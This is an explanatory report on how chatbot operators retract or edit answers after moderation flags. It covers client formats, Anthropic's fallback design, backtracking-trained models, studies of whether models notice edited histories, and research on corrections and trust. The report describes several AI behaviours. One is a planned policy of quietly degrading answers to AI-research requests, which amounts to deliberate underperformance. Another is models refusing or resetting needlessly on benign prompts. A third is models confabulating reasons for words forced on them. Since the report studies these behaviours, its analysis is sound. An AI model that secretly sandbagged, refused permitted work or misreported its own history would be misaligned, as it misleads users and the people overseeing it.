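The evidence that ChatGPT deletes answers after showing them comes from users. In *Content may violate usage*, an undated post on OpenAI's forum, a user reports asking for simple things, such as an email about a survey deadline. ChatGPT would write the text, then immediately delete it and show a message about a possible policy violation. The user had started taking quick screenshots to keep the answers. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* draws a different account from earlier research, in which ChatGPT's website shows an answer only if OpenAI's moderation model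 has not flagged it. The two accounts may describe different periods, or the moderation model might sometimes finish after the text has appeared, but a single forum post isn't enough to tell which.

Microsoft says users of Copilot Chat, its workplace chatbot, can now turn off the harmful content protection filter if their administrator allows it. It gives content moderation and law enforcement as examples of work where this is useful.

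### Google AI Studio

Google AI Studio is a website where developers try out Google's Gemini models and many people write fiction. In spring 2026, users on Google's developer forum reported that the site's filter had started working differently. The user who started the thread *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?* had used the site for more than a year. The user wrote that the filter used to stop a flagged answer at the point of the violation and leave the earlier text on the screen, but now a "Content blocked" notice replaced the whole answer.

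These are user reports, but several people described the same behavior independently. One said that the chatbot gave a complete answer to a prompt about a child eating ice cream in a café with his mother, and then the answer vanished. Someone who appears to be on Google's staff only partly confirmed the reports. They had not seen the change, said the site seemed "to be working as intended", and asked for a screen recording. Another user objected that people would have to record every session to catch something so unpredictable.

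One recording showed a scene in which a character frees a captive from an electronic collar. The text vanished just after the line "He is free…", but the writer still couldn't tell what had caused the flag. The last words on the screen are poor evidence of the cause, since a flag can arrive hundreds of characters after the passage that triggered it.

Erasing the whole answer can be safer than stopping it partway. If a model has written four of the five steps for making a poison, stopping before the fifth leaves the user with most of the recipe. But erasing also affects people whose answers were harmless, and they may account for most of the flags. Suppose a filter wrongly flags a 1,000-word scene after 900 words. If the filter only stops the answer, the writer can continue from there. If it erases the answer, the writer loses the whole scene and can't look for the sentence that triggered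 the filter.

### What the user is left with

| What remains | Example | Can a user who looked away tell that there was an answer? | Can the user tell what was wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The beginning of the answer | AI Studio before the reported change | Yes | Roughly, if the text stops near the violation |
| The end of a sentence | The two-token case in Salesforce's patent | Probably, because the text makes no sense | No |
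| A stock refusal | DeepSeek | No | No |
| A blank | A ChatKit removal with nothing put in its place | No, it could be a fault | No |
| A notice that content is blocked | AI Studio after the reported change | No, the block could have come first | No |
| A notice that the answer was revoked | Alibaba Cloud's sample text | Yes | Only that the operator considers it illegal |
| An answer with one part covered | Dify's Social Security number | Yes | Yes |

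The wording of a notice matters more than whether one appears. "Content blocked" and "The response has been revoked" are both visible placeholders, but a user who was out of the room can learn only from the second that text had been on the screen. A parent who sees "Content blocked" has no reason to wonder whether someone else in the family read the answer before it was removed.

A fragment preserves the most information but can mislead. If the filter stops the chatbot after "Give 10 milliliters" and before "only if the child weighs more than 30 kilograms", the remaining text is more dangerous than the full answer. The fragment may also come with no explanation. When one of Anthropic's filters stops a streamed answer from Claude, the server marks the answer as a refusal but adds no message for the user, and Anthropic tells developers to write their own.

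### Where retraction fails

Retraction works only if the client program recognizes the instruction. Alibaba Cloud warns that its withdrawal message works only if the format matches the customer's application. There is no common format, so Dify uses `message_replace`, ChatKit uses `ThreadItemReplacedEvent`, and Open WebUI, a chat program that people can run on their own computers, uses `replace`. A client program built for one of these would probably ignore the others and leave the text on the screen.

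The operator might not notice if the client fails to carry out an instruction to change or withdraw an answer. The streams that Dify and ChatKit use carry messages only from the server to the client, so they can't confirm that the client followed the instruction. To be sure, the operator has to make the client program report back. Otherwise, the operator's log could list an answer as withdrawn while the user is still reading it. A firewall changes the stream but not necessarily the application's stored copy, so the text could also return when the user reloads the page.

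Retraction also can't remove copies of an answer, and it gives people a reason to make them. The ChatGPT user took screenshots, the AI Studio user kept a recording, and Li advised anyone using DeepSeek in English to save their answers fast. Disabling copy and paste, as in Salesforce's patent, doesn't stop users from photographing the screen. In the patent, this step also comes just before the final pass, after the whole answer has appeared on the screen and the user could have copied it.

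Unlike a reader, a listener can't skip ahead, and speech is slow, at roughly 150 words per minute. A model can write 165 words in under three seconds, but a listener hears only seven or eight of them in that time. If the flag arrives then, the client program can cancel more than a minute of speech that nobody has heard. The operator can't retract the words already spoken and can correct them only by saying something else. The client program also needs a signal to stop the audio. Dify sends audio in separate messages alongside the text. Its `message_replace` contains only new text, and its list of messages includes none for withdrawing audio. Unless the developer handles this case, the screen could show a refusal while the loudspeaker plays the original answer.

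It is safer to check speech before the audience hears it. *Ottilie* (2026) describes an AI host for live shopping broadcasts on the streaming site Twitch. The host sends each sentence to the speech program as soon as it is complete, and a filter checks everything the audience could hear, including viewers' names and chat messages that the host reads aloud. Even with the check, the first sentence of a reply was ready within nine seconds of the request, and the audience heard it about ten seconds after a viewer's message. The developers had cut that delay from about 40 seconds, mostly by other means, such as shorter replies and a faster broadcast setting. Flagging a sentence after it has been spoken would be of almost no use in a live broadcast, since the whole audience hears it at the same time.

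Retraction is weakest when a program has already acted on the text. An agent writes commands, called tool calls, which other software carries out. *Provider safety-filtered LLM responses can still trigger tool execution loops* (2026) is a bug report for DeerFlow, an open-source agent from the Chinese company ByteDance. A user had asked the agent for a summary of the week's political and economic news, and it ran several web searches and tried to write its report to a file. Because of the bug, DeerFlow could still carry out the tool calls in an answer after the model provider's safety filter had cut it short.

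Clearing the screen has no effect on a file the agent has written or a message it has sent. If the parent's chatbot had itself texted the wrong dose to the grandmother, it would have to send her a second message. An operator can avoid this by streaming the text that people read but holding back each command until a monitor has approved it. The delay matters little, because nobody is waiting to read a command.

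## What the model reads on its next turn

Operators have reason to edit the model's context as well as the displayed answer, because a language model builds on whatever text it receives, including its own earlier answers. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, point out that once a model has begun an unsafe answer, it tends to keep producing similar text. Factual errors also carry forward, for example when the model takes a wrong dose from its earlier answer and multiplies it by four.

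Monitors can also reread the history. On Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, the checks cover everything the model reads, including saved memories, files and web search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. A flagged passage that stays in the history can set off the checks again, even if the user's next question is harmless.

### Reset and fallback in Claude

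When one of Anthropic's monitors stops an answer from Claude, the developer's program receives a refusal that usually names the policy area: cyberattacks, biology, building competing AI models, extracting the model's private reasoning, or other harms. The refusal can arrive before the first word or partway through the answer. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard any partial output.

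The request that led to the fragment stays in the history even after the fragment is discarded, so Anthropic requires developers to reset the context before continuing. They can remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the refusal, or clear the whole history. Otherwise, the refusals continue. Anthropic's sample program clears everything, which is simple but can lose information the user needs. If the parent in the medicine example had given the child's weight six messages earlier, the model would no longer receive it. The parent could still see that message on the screen and would have no reason to repeat it.

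Anthropic now advises developers to retry the request on another Claude model, which it calls fallback. It matches its safeguards to each model's abilities, so it may let a weaker model answer a request that it blocks on a stronger one. Developers have to turn fallback on, and they can name up to three models to try in order or let Anthropic choose. If the first model is partway through a streamed answer when the monitor stops it, the handoff works like this:

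1. The server closes the block of text that the first model was writing.
2. It sends a "fallback" block, which names both models and the policy area.
3. The second model receives the text written so far and continues from it on the same stream.

In Anthropic's words, "nothing you have already received is invalidated", so the client program has nothing to clear. Without streaming, the partial text is still on the server when the monitor stops the answer, and the server leaves it out of the response. The second model doesn't receive it either. The developer learns how many tokens the first attempt used, but not what they were. The two modes probably differ because text is hard to take back once it has reached a device.

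The instruction to discard partial output applies when the answer ends in a refusal, because the fragment then has no continuation. If the second model finishes the answer, the fragment is the first part of a complete response, and the developer keeps it. With fallback turned on, an answer ends in a refusal when every model in the sequence has declined, or when the server skipped the next model because it was overloaded. The developer's program therefore has to wait for the final status before deciding whether to keep the text.

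Resetting removes the troublesome text from the history, whereas fallback keeps it and changes which model reads it. For about an hour, the server sends later questions in the same conversation straight to the model that took over, because the original model would predictably decline again on every turn. The server recognizes the conversation by a hash, a short code computed from its text, and does not store the text for this purpose. Anthropic warns that the server may try the original model again at any time.

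On the next turn, the developer's program sends the answer back as part of the history, with some pieces removed:

| Part of the answer | On the next turn |
|---|---|
| The fallback block | Keep it exactly where it was |
| Text from either model | Keep |
| Anything after the last fallback block | Keep |
| Reasoning from before the last fallback block | Drop |
| A request from before that block to run a tool on the developer's side | Drop |
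| A request from before that block to run a tool on Anthropic's servers | Keep if the result came back, otherwise drop |

The history keeps the text from both models, so it matches what the user has read. But at the handoff, the second model receives only the first model's text, apparently with no explanation of who wrote it or why it stopped.

### The notice in the Claude apps

In Anthropic's own apps, fallback is on by default. The user sees a notice that the model has switched and a label on the answer naming the model that wrote it. The rest of the conversation stays with the new model unless the user switches back. Switching back can trigger another fallback if the original request is still in the conversation, so Anthropic suggests editing that message first. If the user turns off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and the user can either edit the message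 or send it to a less capable model.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the same notice and label for two other models, Opus 5 and 5.5. On those models, Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, with no fallback.

A Reddit post copied in OffSeq's *Fable 5 is unusable at this point* quotes a notice that one user saw. According to the notice, Anthropic's measures had "flagged something in this session", which sometimes happens with "safe, normal conversations", and the model had switched to Opus 4.8. The notice did not identify the text that caused the flag, which may not have been something the user typed. This is thin evidence for the wording, and Anthropic may have changed it since.

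Anthropic did not originally plan to notify users about every category. Fable 5's 319-page safety document disclosed that the model would quietly weaken its answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, as Fortune (2026) reported. Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* reports that, after a backlash from researchers and developers, Anthropic apologized and said those requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. The original policy would have changed answers before delivery rather than editing them afterward, but users would have been just as unaware of the change.

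None of the named policy areas covers an ordinary medical mistake, such as a wrong dose, so an operator whose own monitor catches one would have to decide what to do with the conversation history.

### Training a model to abandon its own draft

In 2024, before Anthropic introduced this design, Zhang and colleagues trained two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, to write a special reset token when their own draft turned unsafe and then start again. In one example, a user asks for a manifesto urging workers to commit violence. The model writes "Sure," followed by the reset token, and then asks the user to explain the request in a non-violent way. The server deletes everything up to and including the token before it returns the answer.

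The abandoned draft stays in the model's context during the second attempt, because it may help the model write a safer answer. This is the opposite of cleaning the history, but it lasts only until the answer is complete.

The training had two stages. In the first, the model learned from examples in which an unsafe opening was followed by the reset token and a safe answer. The researchers did not train it to produce the unsafe openings. After this stage, Llama reset on only 0.2% of the safety test prompts. The second stage used pairs of answers to teach the model to prefer a reset after an unsafe opening and to avoid one after a safe opening. Llama then reset on 49.9% of the prompts.

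Across 1,033 test prompts, Llama gave unsafe answers 1.5% of the time, compared with 5.3% for a version given ordinary training on the same data. For Gemma, the rates were 6.1% and 10.6%. (The paper's abstract gives 6.1% as Llama's starting rate, which does not match the results table.) Scores on a general test of helpfulness stayed about the same.

Many of the resets were unnecessary. Llama abandoned half of its drafts, although the ordinary version gave unsafe answers to only about one prompt in 20. In one case, it declined to write a tutorial on fake news, then reset and declined again. On the safety prompts, resetting added about a second to the wait for the first useful word and cut the server's useful output by about 12%. On ordinary tasks, the models almost never reset.

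These results assume that the user never sees the draft. With streaming, the draft is already on the screen when the reset token arrives. A reset can come at any point, so the operator could keep every draft hidden only by holding back the whole answer until it was complete. Alternatively, the client program can clear the screen when it receives the token, which turns the reset into a retraction.

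A full reset is also wasteful if the problem is one phrase in several pages. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) describes a model that can go back to any point and replace only the faulty passage. Operators can adjust how readily it does this for each policy. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) uses a simpler signal, in which the model writes one token for the type of violation and another for the distance to go back. This would suit streaming better than a full reset, because the client program could remove only that much text and use the violation type in a notice.

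### Whether a model notices an edited history

Editing a conversation's history works as intended only if the model treats the edited text as its own. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but forced the answer to be a random word, such as "bread". When Lindsey asked whether they had meant to say it, the models typically replied that it was an accident.

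Lindsey repeated the test, this time adding a pattern associated with the forced word to the model's internal activity just before the word appeared. The models became more likely to claim that they had meant the word, and Claude Opus 4.1 made up reasons for it. Adding the pattern after the word did not have this effect. The models' replies therefore depended partly on whether the word fit their internal state before it appeared, although Lindsey calls such abilities "highly unreliable".

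G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found something similar in Llama-3.1-70B. They asked the model to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but wrote the first words of the answer, "Haggis is", themselves. The model also had to report whether someone else had written its opening. Across five topics, it gave the correct verdict a probability of 56% to 99%. The researchers then replaced the model's internal record of the question with the record of a question that asked about haggis directly. The text of the conversation stayed the same, but the probability fell below 1% for four topics and to 16% for the fifth.

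These tests measure only whether text fits. Correcting a dose from 10 milliliters to 5 would probably pass, since the right dose is at least as plausible as the wrong one. A model that detects a change may also be unable to identify what changed. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) altered the internal activity of open models. The models could often report that something was unusual, but they couldn't reliably name what the researchers had added. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple".

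In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment closest to an edited chat. They asked models to choose between harmless options, such as indie games and blockbuster games, and kept the questions on which a model made the same choice across seven different wordings. They then gave the model a made-up earlier answer in which it had chosen the other option, and asked for its final choice. They separately asked the model whether any of its earlier text had come from somewhere else.

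Claude Opus 4.5 detected only about 9% of the invented answers, though it never mistook a real one for an invented one. In roughly a third of cases, it returned to its usual choice, mostly without identifying the insertion. In the rest, it went along with a preference it had never expressed. When the researchers inserted text into the model's visible reasoning, it detected 35% of the insertions, and 95% with the most helpful prompting.

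An operator's chatbot normally wouldn't be asked such a question. Wang and colleagues also gave 14 models conversations in which they had replaced one of the assistant's turns, and asked the models only to continue. The models almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did so unprompted. In one case, Opus 4.5 disowned an inserted turn in which the assistant boasted about committing fraud.

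A model may disown text for reasons that have little to do with who wrote it. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left behind. Several models were more likely to claim programming work as their own if it had succeeded, but Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful work. Writing style also mattered, since Anthropic's models detected inserted reasoning more often after a different model had reworded it. A stock refusal in the operator's own style is therefore more likely to stand out than a single changed number.

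All of these experiments added or replaced text. A deletion leaves no inserted text to detect, so the model would have only indirect clues, such as a question with no answer after it or a user who refers to something missing from the conversation.

### Whether a model corrects a mistake left in place

An operator might leave the wrong dose in the history and hope that the model corrects it. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, tested how often models do this without prompting. They use "retraction" to mean that the model acknowledges an error, not that anyone removes text. They asked three small models questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City." If a model had answered "Hillary Clinton" but gave a different birthplace for her when asked separately, the researchers inserted the original answer into the model's response and let it continue writing.

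The models had the information they needed to correct themselves but rarely did. On questions like this one, they acknowledged between 11% and 26% of their mistakes. On questions about celebrities' children, the range was 1.5% to 15%. The answers they did take back were usually wrong.

Llama-3.1-8B often stopped too soon to correct itself, ending its sentence straight after the answer in 74% of the first set of cases. When the researchers added "is" after the name to make it continue, it acknowledged 57% of its mistakes instead of 26%. The other two models stopped there in fewer than 6% of those cases, so early stopping does not explain why they corrected themselves so rarely.

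Yang and Jia also found an internal signal that tracked whether the model was treating its answer as true at that moment. The signal often conflicted with what the model answered when asked separately. Pushing the signal toward "false" made the models take back more than 70% of all answers, including many correct ones, while pushing it toward "true" made them take back almost none. After extra training on labeled examples, Llama acknowledged 85% of its mistakes, up from 26%, but the share of its corrections that were justified fell from 90% to 78%.

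These models had 7 or 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which is small by current standards. Yang and Jia left out reasoning models, which often write remarks like "Wait, no" partway through their output. A current chatbot might do much better, but an operator that already knows the right dose doesn't need to rely on that.

### When the user asks about the missing answer

Suppose the operator removes the medicine answer from the parent's screen and deletes it from the history. The parent remembers reading 10 milliliters and asks, "Didn't you tell me 10?" The history no longer contains a dose, so the model will probably reply that it hasn't given one. That reply fits the edited history but misstates what happened in the conversation. The parent may conclude that they misread the answer or saw the number on another website, and never warn the grandmother, whose phone still shows the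 wrong dose. Bing's chatbot gave this kind of denial when it told the Associated Press reporter that it didn't recall their conversation.

The model could also make the opposite mistake. It might take the parent's word and apologize for an error it has no record of, or it might defend the 10.

Replacing the dose creates stronger false evidence. If the operator changes the 10 to a 5 both on the screen and in the transcript the model reads, the model will reply that it said 5 milliliters, and the parent can scroll up and see a 5. The reply and the screen both contradict the parent's memory, and the parent has no way of knowing that the operator changed the number.

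The operator can avoid this by leaving a note in the history that the model can read, for example: "An earlier answer gave a dose of 10 milliliters. The correct dose is 5 milliliters. The user saw the wrong dose for about 30 seconds before the operator removed it. If the user asks, confirm this." The model can then explain the mistake and ask whether the parent has passed the dose on to anyone. The table compares the options using predicted replies, not test results.

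| What the operator does to the history | "How much is that for four doses?" | "Didn't you tell me 10?" | Could the old text trigger the monitor again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the answer unchanged | 40 ml | "Yes", perhaps with a defense of the dose | Yes |
| Deletes the answer | Asks which dose, or works one out again | "I haven't given you a dose" | No |
| Replaces 10 with 5 | 20 ml | "No, I said 5" | No |
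| Deletes the answer and adds a note | 20 ml | "Yes, and that was wrong" | Only if the note repeats the flagged text |

Deleting only the answer also leaves the parent's original question in the history with no reply, so the model may answer it again and could produce the same wrong dose. If the operator deletes the question as well, the history no longer shows what "that" refers to when the parent asks about four doses.

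A note about a wrong dose has to include the number, because the parent needs to know which number to correct. If the operator removed instructions for making a weapon, the note should give only the subject and the reason for the removal, because repeating the instructions would expose the model and the monitor to them again.

Claude's fallback on a streamed answer avoids the mismatch differently, by keeping the text both on the user's screen and in the history. Resetting the context can create the mismatch, because the user may have read half an answer that the model no longer receives. The developer could prevent this by adding a note when resetting.

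The note also has to last as long as the user might ask about the answer. If the service summarizes a long conversation to save space, the summary could keep the 10 milliliters and drop the correction. If the chatbot saved the dose in a memory that carries over between conversations, the operator has to correct it there too, or the wrong dose could reappear in a new conversation that doesn't include the note.

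## What a retraction does to the user's beliefs and trust

A user who has already read an answer may go on believing it after the operator removes it. The retraction may also raise or lower the user's trust in the chatbot. Its effects on belief and trust can differ, since a correction can persuade people that a claim was wrong and also lower their opinion of whoever made it.

No published experiment appears to have measured what people believe, or how much they trust a chatbot, after its answer disappears from the screen. The closest evidence comes from experiments on retracted news reports, from chatbots that correct a mistake and leave it visible, and from users' complaints about moderation.

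### How withdrawn information keeps its influence

Psychologists use the term "continued influence effect" for cases where information still shapes people's reasoning after it has been retracted. In the classic design, which Johnson and Seifert used in 1994, participants read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. An early message implied that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused the fire. Some participants later read that this was wrong, some never got the correction, and some never saw the claim. Everyone then answered questions such as "what could have caused the explosions?"

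People who have read the correction still tend to bring up the flammable liquids. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions* notes that they may do so even if they remember the correction. According to *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*, a correction typically makes people rely on the claim less than they would without one, but often more than if they had never read the claim.

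Researchers disagree about how much a retracted claim continues to influence people. A 2019 meta-analysis by Walter and Tukachinsky, summarized in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), found that corrections reduce the influence of misinformation without eliminating it. How well they work depends on timing, how often people have encountered the claim, and whether the correction fits their worldview. *Vaccination against misinformation* describes retractions as less effective, reducing reliance on a claim only slightly and sometimes not at all. *Did he or didn’t he?* reports three experiments in which participants read something damaging about a person and then a retraction. Only one experiment found any continued influence, and it was small.

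There are two main explanations for why a retracted claim can keep influencing people. One is that they remember both the claim and the correction, but the claim comes to mind easily and the correction takes effort to recall. The other is that readers build a mental picture of what happened and don't fully revise it when they read the retraction, partly because removing the claim would leave part of what happened unexplained.

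In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026) tested the second explanation on 435 people, who read a made-up news report about a waterworks shutdown. A credible journalist or a less credible blogger made the original claim, and a journalist or a blogger retracted it. When readers knew beforehand who was speaking, a journalist's claim had more lasting influence, and a journalist's retraction did more to reduce the original claim's influence. When they found out only after reading each statement, credibility made no difference. This suggests that much of the effect depends on how people interpret a statement as they read it.

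A general warning that arrives after a chatbot's answer may do little to reduce the answer's influence. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested warnings in an experiment with 603 Americans, reported in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. Some participants read a one-sided article that ChatGPT had written in favor of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. The article swayed readers whether the byline named ChatGPT or a person. Adding ChatGPT's own disclaimer, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info.", had no measurable effect on their reasoning. A longer warning before the article made people trust AI less in general but didn't significantly reduce the article's influence.

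In a second experiment, a rebuttal of the article's specific claims did reduce its influence. Only the warning and the rebuttal together eliminated it.

### What helps people let go of a claim

The best-supported advice is to give people a coherent alternative to the withdrawn claim. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) concludes from earlier research that they need one. In the warehouse story, the alternative could be evidence of arson. Hey and colleagues note that the withdrawn claim often keeps some of its influence even when people are given an alternative.

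A correction can safely repeat the mistake. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, an eye-movement study, found that readers relied less on a retracted claim, and remembered the retraction better, when the correction explicitly reminded them of the claim. This contradicts some researchers' earlier worry that repeating a false claim would make it more familiar and therefore more believable.

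People also seem to find it easier to learn something new than to unlearn something. In *Retractions*, Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis found that people changed their beliefs less after a retraction than after new information that should have had the same effect. They also took longer to answer after a retraction and were less accurate, which the researchers attribute to retractions being more complicated to think through.

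There is less evidence on the effect of giving a reason for the error. Spearing and colleagues cite one study in which pointing out a source's conflict of interest or poor record made people rely less on its claims. In another, it made no difference whether the correction blamed deliberate deception or an honest mistake.

Under good conditions, a correction can undo a chatbot's influence completely. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, had Americans talk with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. In the first of three experiments, when the researchers told the model to argue for the theory, belief rose by an average of 13.7 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then told these participants that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted each false claim. Belief fell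 by 17.7 points, to below its starting level.

That correction was made under nearly ideal conditions. It came soon after the false claims, included an admission of the deception and covered each claim in turn, and the participants had been unsure of the theory to begin with. The result is still good evidence that beliefs people get from a chatbot aren't unusually hard to correct.

### What this means for a removed answer

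In these experiments, everyone in the corrected groups saw the correction, but users get no notice of a silent edit. A parent who read "10 milliliters" and didn't look back is in the same position as the participants who never learned that the fire had another cause.

The table applies the findings to the medicine example. The last column is a prediction for a parent who has read and remembered the wrong dose.

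| What the operator does | What the parent learns | Likely effect on belief |
|---|---|---|
| Changes 10 to 5 without notice | Nothing, unless they reread the line | Still believes 10 |
| Replaces the answer with a stock refusal | The chatbot won't discuss the subject | Probably still believes 10 |
| Shows "We removed this answer because it contained an error" | Something in the answer was wrong | Doubts 10 but has no other dose |
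| Adds "The right dose is 5 milliliters" | The right dose | Probably switches to 5 |
| Adds "I told you 10 milliliters. That is the dose for a weaker syrup. The right dose for yours is 5." | The mistake, its cause and the right dose | Most likely to switch to 5 |

The marker in the third row is truthful, but it doesn't replace the retracted answer, which is a problem identified in the retraction experiments. A parent with a feverish child needs a number, and 10 may be the only one they can think of.

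A removal for breaking a policy is different, because an answer can break a policy whether or not it is true. Someone who watches DeepSeek delete an answer about the Xinjiang camps has no reason to believe it any less, and may even take the deletion as a sign that the answer was accurate. If operators use the same wording for both kinds of removal, users have to guess why an answer was removed. The parent might assume that the chatbot isn't allowed to give medical advice and that the dose was fine.

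The retraction experiments probably overstate the problem for text that disappears within a few seconds, because their participants read the whole report, while a chatbot's user may have read only a line or two. A user who didn't reach the dose has no false belief about it to correct. The experiments are a better guide to flags that arrive minutes or days later, after the user has read the answer and perhaps acted on it.

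### Who makes the correction

Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, tested whether a chatbot should correct its own mistakes. In their study, 120 people talked with Drew, a chatbot that made friendly small talk. Drew then made a false statement about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, a third of the participants got a correction from Drew, a third from a web page and a third from "Dr. Kerry", another chatbot that posed as an expert.

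Belief in the false statement fell by 2.6 to 3.0 points on a seven-point scale in all three groups. But participants whom Drew had corrected rated its trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.8 in each of the other groups. The gap in perceived expertise was about as large.

Participants' comments help explain this. Those in the self-correction group took the correction as a sign that the chatbot was honest or could learn. One participant in the expert group decided that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie".

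Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction fixed the error without damaging the chatbot's credibility. Their experiment can't establish this, because in all three groups Drew made a mistake that was then corrected. Trust may have fallen in every group, but less in one. The reported statistics also imply that the analysis covered only 102 people. Sen and Lee do cite an earlier experiment by Bluvstein and colleagues, in which people rated agents that corrected their own errors as more capable than agents that made none.

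The result probably applies to appended corrections too, since Drew's mistake also stayed in the conversation. It suggests that the chatbot should tell the parent about the wrong dose in the same conversation, rather than the operator posting a notice on its help pages. But Drew asked participants for their reasoning, challenged it with evidence and invited them to reflect, so a single line of text might do less for trust.

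The chatbot might also do well to cite another source in its correction. In *How corrective messages persuade in AI era*, participants endorsed corrections of health misinformation modestly more when they carried the name of a government health authority than when they carried a chatbot's. *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* found that AI corrections also worked somewhat better when they came from a more accurate system. A chatbot that has just given the wrong dose lacks both advantages, so it makes sense for it to deliver the correction itself and point to the manufacturer's dosing chart.

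### Apologies

Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, showed 162 people a fictional user pointing out a chatbot's mistake and asked them to choose between two apologies from the chatbot. A rote apology contained only "I'm sorry" and the correct information. An explanatory apology added the cause of the mistake, and an empathic one acknowledged the trouble the mistake might have caused.

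Participants liked explanatory apologies best overall and rote ones least. They preferred explanations most clearly when the chatbot had got the time of a reservation wrong, which is probably the case closest to a wrong dose. When it had invented a citation, they had no clear preference. When it had suggested nursing or teaching to Alice because she was a woman, they preferred empathetic apologies, and some felt that blaming the training data was an excuse.

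These preferences are about someone else's conversation, and every reply included an apology, so they don't show that apologizing increases trust. Alice had also spotted each mistake herself. But with a late flag, the operator usually knows about the error before the user does, and the user may first learn of it from the apology.

*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reviews experiments with robots in which apologies, explanations and promises became less effective at restoring trust as failures accumulated. Breaking a promise to do better hurt trust more than a failure after a simpler apology. Apologies from chatbots are likely to lose their effect in the same way, because a user who has seen five identical apologies has good evidence that the problem continues. An operator whose monitor raises many false alarms would apologize for answers that had nothing wrong with them, which would make its later apologies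 less effective.

### The price of admitting a mistake

*The Corrections Dilemma*, by Freitag, Gochee and colleagues, found that when a news outlet retracted its own story, people's beliefs about the story became more accurate but their trust in the outlet fell. In simulated Twitter feeds, participants saw the outlet retract the story, a third party question it, both, or neither. The retraction corrected beliefs more effectively than the third party's criticism. The experiment had 2,862 participants, according to News Co/Lab's *The Corrections Dilemma* (2023), a summary by one of the research partners.

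This finding and Sen and Lee's can both be true, because the two experiments made different comparisons. Sen and Lee compared a chatbot that corrected itself with one that somebody else corrected. Freitag and colleagues could also compare an outlet that admitted a mistake with one whose mistake never came up. Correcting your own mistake can leave people trusting you more than if someone else had exposed it, but less than if they had never found out.

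*Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* found a similar drawback in two experiments in Chile with 1,472 participants in total. Political fact-checks reduced people's misperceptions but also made them trust the news less and see the media as more biased. The effect was stronger when the fact-check contradicted something that suited the reader's politics. That difference probably matters less for a correction to a medicine dose, because few people have a political stake in it.

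The trade-off plausibly applies to chatbots, since a correction gives the user evidence that the chatbot makes mistakes. The trade-off also gives operators a commercial reason to edit answers silently. But a drop in trust can help the user. In the conspiracy experiments, trust in AI rose more among people the chatbot had argued into a conspiracy theory than among those it had argued out of one. A parent who learns that the chatbot gave the wrong dose may check the next one against the bottle.

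Another possible drawback of a removal marker is that it draws attention to what is missing. A user who would have forgotten an answer might ask for it again or look for it elsewhere. When the answer gave a wrong dose, the operator wants the user to notice the removal, and the eye-movement study suggests that a reminder helps. But if the answer contained weapon instructions, a marker that names the subject could lead a curious user to search for them.

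Operators can avoid many late retractions by holding back the whole answer until a monitor has checked it, but users may then think less of the answer. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found that the same stored text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared all at once. Voters described the all-at-once version as less complete and more often incorrect. Releasing checked text one sentence at a time, as SentGuard does, might preserve most of the advantage of gradual display.

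### What users say about moderation

The largest body of evidence on how users experience moderation by AI tools comes from a University of Chicago study, *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers read the policies of 14 tools that generate text or images, including ChatGPT, Claude and Midjourney. They then searched seven Reddit forums for posts about moderation during creative work, such as writing fiction or making pictures. From 1,123 relevant posts, they randomly sampled 130, with 3,839 comments, and at least two researchers coded each one.

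The policies generally covered what the tools forbid, but were vague about what happens afterward. Some operators reserve the right to remove or blur an output after the tool generates it. Only five of the 14 clearly described a way to appeal outside the courts, and most of those appeals were for account restrictions, not removed content.

On Reddit, users of all six tools in the sample gave examples of moderation blocking plainly malicious requests, and some were glad of it. Users of five of the six complained that explanations were unclear. They often got only a general notice of a policy violation, or a refusal that didn't identify which words were the problem. One ChatGPT user described rewriting a message ten times to find out what had triggered the filter.

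Some people responded by censoring themselves. A user of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, described dropping ideas for fear of "triggering arbitrary warnings", and eventually stopped using the tool. In a summary by the University of Chicago, Gao said that opaque moderation had "hampered the users' creativity and sense of agency".

The study can't show how common these reactions are. The researchers searched for words such as "censor", "ban" and "block", which tend to turn up complaints, and satisfied users have less reason to post. Many of the examples involve blocked requests or images, not text that disappeared. Still, a vanished answer is likely to cause the same confusion, and the user also loses text they have already seen.

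Reviews of AI apps show a similar pattern. In *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps* (2025), 23% of users complained that censorship kept them from generating mature or violent stories, while 6% said the filters let inappropriate content through.

### Explaining a removal

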